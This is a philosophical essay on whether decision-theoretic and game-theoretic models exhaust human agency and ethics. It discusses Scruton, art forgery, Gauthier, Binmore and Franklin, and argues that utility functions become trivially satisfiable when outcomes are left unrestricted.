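In *Roger Scruton's Fallacious Argument in "On Human Nature"* (2017), the political theorist Larry Arnhart accuses Scruton of attacking a straw man. He says that most biologists since Darwin have accepted that differences in kind emerge from differences in degree. Darwin wrote that the minds of humans and other animals differ only in degree, but he also held that only humans reflect on life and death, judge their own past actions and habitually use articulate language. Arnhart suggests that these capacities emerged once our ancestors' brains reached a certain size and complexity. He also points out that the physicist Sean Carroll, a thorough naturalist, uses the same example of a painting in *The Big Picture*.

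The charge that Scruton attacks a straw man is only partly fair. His essay replies to the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who thinks that neuroscience will replace our everyday theory of beliefs and desires, as better theories generally replace worse ones. His reminder that the picture contains a face is relevant to her view. Biologists who accept emergence agree with him about the face but disagree about whether science has to stop at the paint. Arnhart, who argues that it doesn't, points out that ethologists already infer what an animal feels from how it moves, and he sees no reason why biologists could not study self-consciousness and morality too. Scruton could reply that these ethologists are using the concept of a mind, which is not a concept of cell biology. But then his objection applies only to biologists who limit themselves to the vocabulary of cells and genes, and few who study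 behaviour do that.

Carroll's use of the example is more damaging than the straw man. In *Downward Causation*, Carroll says that we can talk about human beings as agents who do things for reasons, as collections of cells, or as atoms, and that reductionists regard some of these descriptions as more complete than others. Carroll and Scruton could agree about everything on a portrait's canvas and still disagree about whether persons are beyond the reach of science, so the portrait cannot settle that dispute.

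### A forgery, a copy and a viewer

Even if the face "eludes" the theory of pigments, chemistry can help answer questions about art, as the case of the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren shows. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Vermeer, hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a Vermeer masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum bought it. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested Van Meegeren over another supposed Vermeer, which had gone to Hermann Göring. He confessed that he had painted both, but some experts refused to believe him. A commission under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans then found that the paint contained a type of synthetic resin first made commercially in the early twentieth century, long after Vermeer's death in 1675.

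In the 1960s Bernard Keisch and colleagues confirmed the result by another method. White lead paint contains a radioactive form of lead, half of which decays every 22 years, and a little radium, which slowly produces more of it. Smelting removes most of the radium, so in new paint the lead decays at a much higher rate than the radium does. Over the centuries the excess disappears. If L is the lead's rate of decay today, R the radium's (which hardly changes) and L₀ the lead's rate when the paint was new, then after t years

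L − R = (L₀ − R) × 2^(−t/22).

For *The Supper at Emmaus*, L was 8.5 and R was 0.8 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. If the paint were 300 years old, L₀ would have to be 0.8 + 7.7 × 2^(300/22), or about 98,000, far too high for any plausible lead ore.

Whether Vermeer painted a picture is a question about art, and here chemists answered it. Their report on the resin did not need to mention Vermeer, but together with the date of his death and the history of plastics, it ruled him out. So a description can omit something and still settle a question about it. MacKay accepts that, similarly, if a brain tumour is causing a man's hallucinations, the account of his brain may be the one that matters. This counts against Scruton's stronger claim that the two ways of understanding are incommensurable. The chemical analysis did not show, however, whether Bredius had been wrong to find the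 picture beautiful.

A perfect copy raises the opposite problem, because it is chemically identical to the original. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* next to a copy that nobody can tell from it by looking. Even if the copy matched the original molecule for molecule, Rembrandt would have painted only one of them. Arthur Danto extends the point from who made a picture to what it is about. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), he imagines a row of identical red squares. One depicts the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it, another is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, and another is not a work of art, only a thing with red paint on it.

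If Goodman and Danto are right, what a picture is does not supervene on the canvas alone, since two physically identical canvases can differ in this respect. It may still supervene on the canvas together with its history, including what the painter intended. Scruton's own example fits this. He says that Simonetta Vespucci modelled for Botticelli's Venus but the painting is not of her. The same paint in the same places could have been a portrait of Simonetta if Botticelli had meant it to be.

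MacKay overlooks this when he says that you can't have the flashing of the lamp without the message. A loose connection could produce the same flashes without anyone having sent a message. Coghill observes that the relation MacKay describes has the same basic definition as supervenience, and proposes widening it to allow for ambiguity of meaning. The point about the lamp also applies to people. An exact physical duplicate of Ana created this morning would not have made the promise that Ana made to Ben last week. This shows that facts about Ana depend on more than her body at one moment, as Scruton accepts when he calls personhood relational, but it doesn't show that she is irreducible.

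Scruton's argument is weaker when it turns to the viewer. A theory of pigments does not explain why people see faces in paint, because that requires a theory of viewers. Psychologists have part of one. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues reported on C.K., a man who had great difficulty recognising objects by sight after a head injury but recognised faces normally. When they showed him pictures in the style of Arcimboldo, who painted heads made of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but not the objects that composed them. Other patients recognise objects but not faces. Together, these cases suggest that the brain processes faces at least partly separately from other objects. With enough knowledge of this kind, and of the canvas, a scientist could predict which arrangements of paint people will see as faces.

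A theory like that would explain much of what Scruton's comparison makes mysterious, although it would have to use the concept of a face. It would not answer every question we ask about a portrait. Gutting's examples are why the artist chose a particular flesh tone, whether the face expresses pain or anger, and whether it adds to the picture. A theory of viewers could help with the question about pain or anger, but whether the face makes the picture better depends on more than what viewers see in it.

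### Chemistry is finer and a model is coarser

Even if Scruton is right about paintings and brains, his comparison is the wrong way round for decision theory, because a chemist's description contains far more detail than anyone notices in the painting. Given a full record of which pigment lies where, a skilled enough copyist could reproduce the picture, including the face, just as MacKay's physicist could reproduce the flashes. The face is puzzling because a description can omit it and still include everything physical on the canvas.

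The model of Ana's evenings is not complete in that way. Nobody could reconstruct Ana from its three utilities, or even tell her apart from Ben, who has the same three.

A closer parallel is the perspective geometry of the picture. Imagine the painter's eye at a fixed point, with the canvas upright at a distance d in front of it. A point in the scene that is x to the right of the eye, y above it and z in front of it belongs on the canvas at

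(dx/z, dy/z),

measured from the spot directly opposite the eye. If the canvas is half a metre away, the top of a tower that rises 2 metres above eye level at a distance of 10 metres goes 0.5 × 2/10 metres, or 10 centimetres, above that spot. So does the top of a tower that rises 4 metres above eye level at 20 metres. The geometry fixes where things go on the canvas but not how large or far away they are, just as Ana's utilities fix her choices among lotteries but not how much the concert means to her.

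In 1953 Rudolf Wittkower and B. A. R. Carter used this geometry to work out the floor plan of the building in Piero della Francesca's *Flagellation of Christ*. The geometry would be the same in a fresco or an oil painting, and it leaves out the colours and the identity of everyone in the scene. Explaining these omissions doesn't require a theory of emergence.

MacKay also used projection as an example. According to Coghill, he counted two flat projections of the same solid object as complementary descriptions of it. A cylinder looks like a circle from above and a rectangle from the side. Both views are accurate, but a sphere also looks like a circle from above. A rational-agent model is more like one of these views than like a chemical analysis. *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (MacKay, 1985) also gives an example of a coarse description of people. The person who runs the weighing machine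 at a boxing match, MacKay says, does not need to see human beings only as heavy objects.

Scruton's example of altruism fits decision theory better than his painting does. Evolutionary theorists who use game theory define altruism as benefiting another organism to one's own detriment. By this definition, a soldier ant that marches into flames threatening the anthill and an officer who throws himself on a grenade to save his platoon are both altruists. As Scruton points out, the definition cannot distinguish the two, although the officer understands what he is doing and what he will lose. The definition leaves this out because it is coarse, and a detailed enough neuroscience would show a very large difference between the officer and the ant.

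Like the bridges of Königsberg, the painting shows that a true description can leave out what matters most, and this applies to decision theory too. The painting also suggests that some things can't be reduced to a physical description, but that point doesn't carry over. If a description contains every physical detail of a canvas and still doesn't mention the face, there is some reason to think that talking about the face takes different concepts. A utility function leaves out most of the detail about a person anyway, so the absence of any particular thing is no evidence that science could not describe it. Ana's fondness for her friends is missing from her utility function whether or not a neuroscientist could one day account for it, so a strict materialist can agree that she is more than her utility function.

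MacKay's point about the physicist also applies to the economist, who does nothing wrong by leaving out Ana's fondness for her friends unless he also makes the constitutive claim. Similarly, the weighing machine can leave out a boxer's courage when recording his weight, but omitting it would be a serious fault in an account of what makes him a boxer.

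## The reduction objection, premise by premise

One can write out the objection that a person is more than a rational-agent model of her as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A rational-agent model represents a person only by her options, beliefs, preferences and rule of choice.
2. Human agency has features that these do not represent.
3. An account that omits part of what a thing is does not exhaust that thing.
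4. Therefore, a rational-agent model does not exhaust human agency.

The argument is valid, but it concludes only that the model is not a complete description of human agency. That could be true even if the model predicted every choice Ana ever made. Some people who press the objection go on to say that decision theory and game theory can therefore contribute nothing to ethics. That much stronger claim needs an extra premise.

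### Testing the premises

Premise 3 is close to a definition of "exhaust" if it is about complete description. An account can omit most of a thing and still settle one question about it, as Euler's proof did for the bridges of Königsberg. But this doesn't help someone who makes the constitutive claim, because they think the model covers everything there is to being an agent.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but preferences can include more than critics tend to suppose. The economist Gary Becker (1992) says that to understand discrimination against minorities, one has to widen preferences to include prejudice and hatred. In his model, a prejudiced employer who pays a minority worker a wage of w acts as if the cost were w(1 + d), where d measures the strength of his prejudice. If d is 0.2, he treats a wage of €20 an hour as €24, so he would rather pay €23 to someone from another group who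 does the same work. The model therefore measures his prejudice in money and predicts whom he will hire.

That leaves premise 2, which needs the most argument. The number d measures only what the employer will pay to avoid hiring certain people. It can be the same whether he hates them or only dreads what his friends would say.

The same thing happens with moral motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) discusses several answers to the question of why someone should keep a promise when the other side has already kept theirs. Plato's answer was that injustice corrupts the soul, Aquinas's that sinners suffer after death, and Henry Sidgwick's that the promise-breaker will feel guilty. A game theorist can subtract any of these harms from the payoff for breaking the promise. Suppose Ana and Ben have promised each other to cooperate in their prisoner's dilemma,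 and Ben has already done so. Before any subtraction, Ana gets 3 if she keeps her promise and 5 if she breaks it. If the game theorist subtracts more than 2 from the payoff for breaking it, she will keep it, whether the subtraction represents fear of hell or distress at having wronged Ben.

A defender can reply that a fuller model would list "going to hell" and "having wronged Ben" as separate outcomes, and would then correctly predict that only the fear of hell disappears if Ana loses her faith. This is a good reply, but it puts the difference between the two motives in the labels. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would still hold if the theorist called the outcomes x and y. To interpret the labels, the theorist relies on an understanding of guilt and fear that did not come from the theorem.

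This makes premise 2 plausible without proving it. The objector still has to name a feature of agency itself, not just of Ana's circumstances or feelings, that no choice of outcomes and utilities could represent. The main candidates are commitments, judgements about one's own desires, and the standpoint of a person who is still deciding.

### Could mathematics describe a whole brain?

Someone might object that there is more to mathematics than utility functions. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how the voltage V across the membrane of a nerve cell changes with time:

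C·dV/dt = I − Σ gᵢ(V − Eᵢ).

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current entering from outside. Each term of the sum is the current carried by one kind of ion. In each term, gᵢ measures how easily those ions cross the membrane, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which their flow stops. Suppose scientists could write and solve equations like this for every cell in Ana's brain, and used them to predict that she would go to dinner. According to the reduction objection, mathematics would then have captured all of her.

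Even if it had, the equations would not be a rational-agent model. They contain voltages and currents, but no options, beliefs, preferences or rule of choice, so premise 1 doesn't apply to them and the conclusion is unaffected. The scientists could work out Ana's preferences by running the simulation many times with different invitations. But they would be building a much coarser model on top of the first, and the objection would apply to that second model.

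Some economists attach utility functions to neurons or groups of neurons, as the philosopher and economist Don Ross notes in *The Economic Agent* (2012). In their models, though, the agent is the group of neurons, and Ana is at most the place where several such agents interact. The example of the brain refutes the idea that no mathematics can describe human beings, but the reduction objection never depended on that idea. Scruton's painting raised the question of whether the equations would be a complete account of Ana, and decision theory has no bearing on that question.

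### Does anyone claim that the models are exhaustive?

Becker, the obvious candidate for a reductionist, claims that every kind of behaviour falls within his framework, but the framework could still leave out a great deal about each kind. His publisher credits him with "a unified framework for understanding all human behavior" in its description of *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), and the essays in the book cover crime, marriage, fertility and even behaviour that seems irrational. In his introduction, however, Becker grants that much behaviour remains a puzzle and that other disciplines contribute significantly to understanding it.

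The economist Robin Hanson defends economists along these lines. In 2018 the novelist John Lanchester complained that a book by Hanson and Kevin Simler about hidden motives reduced complex behaviour to simple rules. Hanson replied that the law of conservation of momentum applies to everything, but nobody can use it to predict which hand you will raise next. He had once said in an interview that well over 90% of behaviour in a rich society comes down to signalling, or showing off one's qualities. He explained that signalling could shape the main patterns in 90% of areas of life and still account for far less than 90% of the details.

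Hanson is right that "this applies to everything" doesn't mean "there is nothing but this", and that a critic who only points to the complexity of human life has not shown any particular economic claim to be false. But in his defence he concedes the conclusion of the reduction objection. If utility maximisation is like the conservation of momentum, describing someone as a utility maximiser is very far from a complete description of them.

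Milton Friedman's defence is more modest still. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he observed that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player acts as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths, though nobody thinks he works them out. Friedman thought economists should likewise judge the assumption that people maximise utility by its predictions. According to Ross, Friedman took it for granted that consumers and firms exist and doubted only that economic theory describes them truly. If so, Friedman can't have thought the theory describes them completely.

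Ross goes further and argues that economists since the Second World War have not, in practice, been describing people at all. In his view, an economic agent is a theoretical construction, like a field in physics. He illustrates this with the difference between a salary and an income. An economist's "income" is the most a person could have spent during the year while ending it as wealthy as she began. If Ana earned €40,000 and her savings lost €10,000 in value, her income in this sense was €30,000, which would not appear on her payslip. Ross thinks telling economists to give up agents and study people directly would be as silly as telling physicists to give up fields and go back to generalising about rocks and tables.

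Ross's best evidence comes from general equilibrium theory, which describes how prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. The agents in this theory rank all possible states of the world and never change their minds. If the theorist identifies an agent with a utility function, a new utility function means a new agent. So if Ana stops liking concerts next year, she will be the same person but a different agent. Ross takes this as an excellent reason not to identify such agents with people. It also slightly supports premise 2, since people remain the same agents when their tastes change, at least in the ordinary sense of "agent".

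Ross admits the separation is harder to maintain when economists give advice. They recommend policies because those policies would make people better off. If the agents in their theory are not at least idealised people, it is unclear why anyone should care whether an allocation is efficient for those agents. An economist who says the agent was never meant to be a person can't easily use the agent's preferences to decide what is good for Ana.

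Other defenders concede this outright. *In Defense of Selfish Rationalism* (2010), a blog post supporting egoistic models in political science, begins by granting that these models explain large and important areas of behaviour poorly, and some hardly at all. The reduction objection therefore applies to few of the social scientists whom critics usually accuse. It really applies to the constitutive claim, which is held mostly by philosophers.

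### From "not everything" to "nothing"

Since most economists can accept the conclusion of the reduction objection, it is natural for their critics to want something stronger. To get from "these models do not exhaust human agency" to "these models can teach ethics nothing", one could add this premise:

5. Only an account that exhausts human agency can teach ethics anything.

This premise is false. A doctor's account of pain does not exhaust human agency, but anyone who wants to treat patients well should learn from it. Game theory has taught ethics something too. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit imagined two soldiers, each with a mortar, who have to hold a mountain pass. If both stay, they will stop the enemy but will probably be injured. If both run, the enemy will capture them. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies. Each does better by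 running, whatever the other does, so they face another prisoner's dilemma.

The soldiers can't solve their problem just by promising each other to stay, because each would do better by breaking the promise, so neither has any reason to believe the other. Ullmann-Margalit argued that they need something that has the same effect as chaining them to their mortars, such as a shared norm of keeping promises and punishing those who don't. This is an insight into what promising is for, and it doesn't depend on the soldiers being nothing more than the four pairs of numbers in a table.

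A more careful critic would replace premise 5 with the claim that the models omit exactly what ethics is about. The philosopher Robert Solomon makes a similar claim in *Game Theory As A Model For Business And Business Ethics* (1999). He also calls game theory "dangerous and demeaning" because it encourages an obsession with measurable outcomes and a false sense of competition. He says that a person who really practised its form of rationality "would be something of a monster".

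The game theorist Ken Binmore (1999), in *Game Theory and Business Ethics*, replied that no game theorist he knew practised the theory that Solomon was attacking. He compared himself to an innocent man who has to explain why he beats his wife. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) defends game theory by arguing that it assumes nothing about players' motives except that they pursue their goals consistently, so even a saint can have a utility function.

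Solomon tried to anticipate this reply. He granted that in repeated games the best strategy may be to return trust with trust, but objected that even these refined models keep "utility maximization and the non-cooperative stance". If he meant an unfriendly attitude, he misread a technical term. A game is non-cooperative when nothing outside it can enforce an agreement, so the players can still be friends.

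Hudík, in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, supports Binmore by arguing from history that selfishness was never at the core of the economists' model, so its critics are attacking a straw man. This may be true of the core, but the defence of *selfish* rationalism shows that some social scientists explicitly add selfishness to the model. Mathiesen (1999), in *Game Theory in Business Ethics*, argues that critics keep making this mistake, if it is one, because the usual presentation of game theory misleads them. Students first meet the theory through two criminals deciding whether to betray each other. She concludes that game theory isn't committed to any view of human motivation and so can't be a complete ethical theory, but that it isn't contrary to ethics either.

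Mathiesen's verdict on the theory seems right, but it leaves part of Solomon's complaint unanswered. As *Ethics, Morality, and Game Theory* summarises him, he thinks that a good person does the right thing without hesitating, and that someone who first checks whether it maximises her self-interest has had one thought too many. Binmore's "as if" defence doesn't answer this, because Solomon is talking about people who use the theory as a manual. Whether studying the theory leads people to use it that way is an empirical question. Solomon cites a 1993 paper by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, who found that economics students defected in about 60% of their prisoner's dilemmas and other students in about 39%. Some of that difference may arise because less cooperative people choose to study economics.

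### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier used game theory to argue that it is rational to be moral even for someone who cares only about her own utility. If he was right, we could explain why we should keep our promises even with a model that omits every moral feeling.

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses whatever brings her the most utility at the time. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Suppose Ana and Ben can see each other's dispositions. With the payoffs of their original dilemma, the choice between dispositions looks like this:

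| | Ben is constrained | Ben is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is constrained | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Ana is straightforward | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Ana never does worse by being constrained, and if Ben is constrained too, she does better.

People can't see each other's dispositions perfectly, and Gauthier allowed for this. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser, who then exploits her. In all other cases, both players defect. With Ana's payoffs, the average results are

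constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,
straightforward: 1 + 4rq.

The constrained maximiser does better on average if

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

For the argument to work, recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as misplaced trust if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is. So the argument works best among people who are already mostly moral and good at judging character.

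Even where Gauthier's argument works, it shows that the disposition is worth having, and critics doubt that this makes each *act* rational. Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, and the threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier would say that keeping a promise is different, but he needs an argument for the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his replies have not satisfied the critics, and his approach has had less influence than other attempts to reconcile morality with self-interest.

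Another complaint is that Gauthier gives the wrong reasons. Suppose a man robs a sleeping stranger and nobody ever finds out. On Gauthier's account, the man's mistake was to have a disposition that would exclude him from profitable cooperation. The stranger's loss enters the explanation only because people like the stranger would not have agreed to terms that permitted it. But most of us think the robbery was wrong because of what it did to the stranger. H. A. Prichard argued more generally in 1912 that proving that an act is in our interest can make us want to do it but cannot show that we ought to. The complaint also matters in practice, because Gauthier accepted that animals, and people so severely disabled that they have nothing to offer in a bargain, fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

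Gauthier has a partial reply. He never denied that most people care about strangers, and those who do can act on that concern. He wanted a reason that would also bind somebody who doesn't care, and the stranger's loss gives such a person no reason to act. That project is interesting, but the sleeping stranger is a good reason to reject the further claim that being moral *consists* in striking this bargain, which is the same kind of claim about morality as the constitutive claim is about agency.

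### Evolution and fairness

Gauthier asked what rational people would choose. Evolutionary game theorists ask which kinds of behaviour spread when successful ones become more common. They don't need to assume that anyone reasons well, so their models can apply even to plants and bacteria.

Repetition makes a great difference here. Suppose that Ana plays the prisoner's dilemma again and again with different members of a community, and that everyone knows everyone's record. After each round there is a chance δ of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986: cooperate with anyone innocent and defect against anyone guilty, where the guilty are those who have defected against an innocent partner. If everybody follows the rule, Ana can expect a total of

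3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she cheats once, she gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). She does better by following the rule if δ is more than a half. So honesty can last in a community where people expect to keep meeting, even if no one is unselfish.

But the same calculation supports much less attractive customs. If everyone always defects, nobody can do better by cooperating alone, so universal defection is stable too. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that almost any norm can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. A community can maintain a caste system by punishing people who befriend members of a lower caste, and another can maintain promise-keeping the same way.

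Binmore builds a theory of fairness on these foundations. He starts from vampire bats, which die if they fail to find blood for several nights in a row. A hungry bat begs from its neighbours in the roost, and they are much more likely to regurgitate some blood for it if it has fed them in the past. Binmore thinks that human fairness also began as a way of sharing food as insurance. Anthropologists report that hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, Greenland and Paraguay all shared food, especially meat, very equally. But they hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it, and shared mostly because the others would punish them if they didn't.

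On this view, fairness helps people choose between equilibria. Suppose two people each claim none, half or all of a bottle of wine, and they fight if their claims add up to more than one bottle. Claiming half each is an equilibrium, but so is one person claiming everything while the other claims nothing. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't favour either outcome, but a norm of equal shares favours the even split. Binmore says that we solve hundreds of such problems, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash up, without noticing them. Choosing between equilibria seems a much better model of everyday morality than the prisoner's dilemma, in which, as he says, the dice are loaded against cooperation as heavily as they could be.

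Binmore takes this as a complete explanation of why fairness has authority over us. He says that if our ancestors had happened on another way of sharing, its norms would now seem just as well founded to us. The philosopher and mathematician James Franklin thinks that evolutionary models used in this way "really are corrosive" of ethics. The biologist Martin Nowak shows how natural selection can favour cooperation, but points out that it can also favour nepotism and tribal warfare. Franklin adds rape and genocide, mentioning an estimate that Genghis Khan has 16 million living descendants. If all we can say about kindness is that it helped our ancestors' genes to spread, we have no basis for calling kindness good and genocide evil.

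Franklin is right that explaining how a practice arose does not justify it, and Boyd and Richerson's result supports the same point from within game theory. But it doesn't follow that the explanation undermines the practice. Franklin's own earlier paper, *On the Parallel Between Mathematics and Morals* (2004), gives the best reason to doubt that it does. A calculator's wiring causes it to show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but Franklin argues that the wiring is only part of the explanation. The other part is that 2 + 2 = 4, because the engineers designed the wiring to follow arithmetic. Our brains might similarly follow moral truths, and then a causal account of our moral beliefs would not count against those truths.

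A sceptic such as the philosopher Sharon Street would answer that natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, regardless of what is morally true. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is any reason to expect creatures that evolved in this way to recognise moral truths, if any exist, and a table of payoffs can't settle that.

### Equal worth

Franklin holds that ethics, like mathematics, rests on truths about structure, the most important being the equal worth of persons. On this view, murder is wrong because it destroys something of value, and rules and rights follow from that value. He considers economic models compatible with objective ethics, because an interest in one's children's education can create a market in school fees just as a desire for fast cars can create a market in Lamborghinis.

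He uses Archimedes' proof of the law of the lever to show how much can follow from equality. A weight of 2 hangs one unit to the left of the pivot of a weightless beam, and a weight of 1 hangs two units to the right. Archimedes flattens each weight like clay and spreads it evenly around the point where it hung. The heavier weight now covers the beam from 3 units left of the pivot to 1 unit right of it, and the lighter one from 1 to 3 units right. Together they form an even layer that reaches 3 units in each direction. This layer must balance by symmetry, so the original weights balanced too.

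Archimedes' proof needs more than symmetry. The physicist Ernst Mach objected in the nineteenth century that it also assumes that spreading a weight evenly around its centre doesn't change its effect on the beam, which is close to what Archimedes wanted to prove. Ethics has a similar difficulty. Franklin accepts that the equality of persons doesn't by itself decide whether people should have equal opportunities or equal outcomes. Deciding that requires further premises about what is good for people, which are often disputed.

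The comparison with mathematics is also weaker on certainty. Franklin says that people who once saw nothing wrong with slavery had a limited perspective, like people who never needed numbers above 40. But he also grants that ethics without equal worth has been commonplace. Plato and Aristotle hardly had the idea, and Peter Singer rejects it today because he holds that equal *interests* count equally, whether they belong to a person or an animal. It would be hard to find a comparable group of mathematicians who lack or reject the idea that 2 + 2 = 4.

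Franklin suggests that equal worth could already be present in the models. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner goes free if only he confesses and gets life if only the other does. They get 1 year each if both stay silent and 10 years each if both confess. Franklin imagines a guard who secretly sympathises with them and counts a year of either man's life as an equal loss. If a life sentence means 40 years, the total is 2 years if both stay silent, 20 if both confess, and 40 if only one does, so the guard will hope that both stay silent. Franklin concludes that it is natural to read the symmetry between the players as a symmetry of moral worth.

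This reading is possible, but the game doesn't require it. Franklin says that symmetry creates the dilemma, but the dilemma can arise without it. If Ben's utilities are 4 for mutual cooperation, 9 for exploiting Ana, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being her victim, while hers stay at 3, 5, 1 and 0, the payoffs are no longer symmetrical. Each player still does better by defecting, and both still end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Symmetrical payoffs also don't imply that the players have dignity, since two rival supermarkets can have them. Nor does a table with the same numbers for Ana and Ben show that they have the same amount at stake, because utilities can't be compared between people. The guard can add up the prisoners' losses only because he has decided to count their years equally.

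In his later paper, Franklin says that realism about ethics has to come from outside mathematics, for example from an insight into the worth of persons. John Rawls's original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be, illustrates this. Rawls presented it as an interpretation of Kant. Binmore thinks it appeals to us because it resembles the norms by which our ancestors shared food. Franklin thinks it relies on the equal worth of the people choosing, and points out that Rawls uses moral language to explain why they should all have an equal say. A calculation of what self-interested people would choose in the original position gives the same answer whichever of the three is right about why it should matter to us.

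## Whether a utility function can be found for everything a person does

A defender of rational-agent models can answer most counterexamples by adding something to the outcomes, as the game theorist did when he subtracted guilt from Ana's payoff for breaking a promise. The mathematics doesn't limit what he can add. But if he can add anything, some utility function will fit whatever a person does, so finding one that fits gives us no information about her. If he has to keep to a fixed list of outcomes, his theory has real implications for how people behave, and some of them are false.

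### A function that fits any behaviour

Suppose Ana spends each of twenty evenings at a concert, at dinner or at home. There are 3²⁰ ways of doing this, or about 3.5 billion. Call each of them a history, and call the one she actually lives through h\*. Now define

u(h) = 1 if h = h\*, and u(h) = 0 for every other history.

A different choice on any evening would have led to a history with a utility of 0, so every choice she made maximised u. This holds whether she followed a careful plan or rolled a die each night. The same construction works for a creature that only twitches on the ground. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives an example in which the creature's utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. The essay discusses an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who concluded that something can maximise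 a utility function without having a goal in any ordinary sense.

Nobody could have used u to predict what Ana would do. After nineteen evenings, three functions of this kind fit her record, one for each way of spending the twentieth, and only her next choice shows which of them is right. Nor does u explain her choices. It would be circular to say that Ana went to the concert on the seventh evening because that history had the highest utility, since it was given the highest utility because she went.

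In the earlier example, a utility of 0.7 for dinner was enough to predict Ana's choice between two gambles she had not yet been offered. This worked because dinner was the same outcome in every gamble, so we could use her choice in one case to predict her choice in another. When the outcomes are whole histories, she lives through only one of them, and we can't use any of her choices to predict another.

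Economists have long known about this problem. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, quotes Paul Samuelson's 1937 remark that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result" from assuming that people maximise utility. Hodgson thinks the assumption is unfalsifiable but not a tautology, because people might be maximising nothing, even though no evidence could establish this. He is right if utility is a real quantity in people's minds. But if "Ana maximises utility" only means that some function has its highest value at what she did, then the function u makes the claim true, and it could not have been false.

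### Fixing the outcomes in advance

A theorist can make the theory testable by specifying beforehand which outcomes count. The simplest choice is money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cares only about their own money should therefore accept any offer above zero. Players in experiments often don't behave this way, and Hodgson says their behaviour fits a concern for things like honour, custom and fairness. He concludes that experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their explicit payoffs, but that no experiment could refute the claim that they maximise utility.

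There are everyday counterexamples too. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) points out that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If the outcomes are only money and driving time, both trips save $10 and take equally long. Ten dollars should, if anything, matter slightly more to someone who is about to spend two thousand.

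One can always say that these shoppers enjoy a good bargain and that the groceries are the better bargain. Meacham and Weisberg admit that this is possible. But they say that if utility has to include every impulse, bias and habit that gets in the way of what we want, it is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". The claim that people maximise utility is then trivial.

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, call utility maximisation a template, which has no empirical content until someone fills it in. They think it is pointless to attack or defend the template. One of their examples is William Niskanen's model, from the early 1970s, of why the public sector grows. Niskanen assumed that officials try to maximise their department's budget because their salary, reputation and power increase with it, and he concluded that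 departments produce more than the legislature wants. Critics replied that the legislature controls the money, and that the easiest way for an official to earn more may be promotion to another department, which he might win by cutting his present budget. Niskanen could have kept the template by answering that such officials maximise their utility in some other way, but he would then have lost his prediction that departments produce too much.

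Researchers who want to know whether an AI system has goals also have to restrict the functions they consider. Xu and Rivera (2024), for instance, ask in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many functions that each reward only a few situations.

### The last apple

Outcomes that have nothing to do with money can cause the same trouble. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking it would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second. From {x, y} she chooses x, and from {x, y, z} she chooses y.

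The guest's choices violate *contraction consistency*, which economists also call Sen's condition α. The condition requires a person who chooses an option from a larger set to choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function without ties satisfies this condition, because the best option in a set is also the best in any subset that includes it. The guest chooses y when z is available but x when z is not. No utility function over x, y and z fits both choices, since the first requires u(y) to be greater than u(x) and the second requires the opposite.

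Few people would call her irrational, and the obvious way to fit a utility function to her choices is to describe the outcomes more fully. We can give "taking the last apple" a utility of 0, "taking nothing" 1, and "taking an apple and leaving another" 2. With one apple in the basket, she compares 0 with 1 and takes nothing. With two, she compares 2 with 1 and takes an apple.

The repair seems right for this guest, but it works by ensuring that contraction consistency no longer applies, since taking apple y is no longer a single option that belongs to both sets. If a theorist writes the whole menu into every outcome, no outcome appears on two menus, so nobody can violate the condition, however erratic their choices are. The function for Ana's twenty evenings works the same way on a larger scale.

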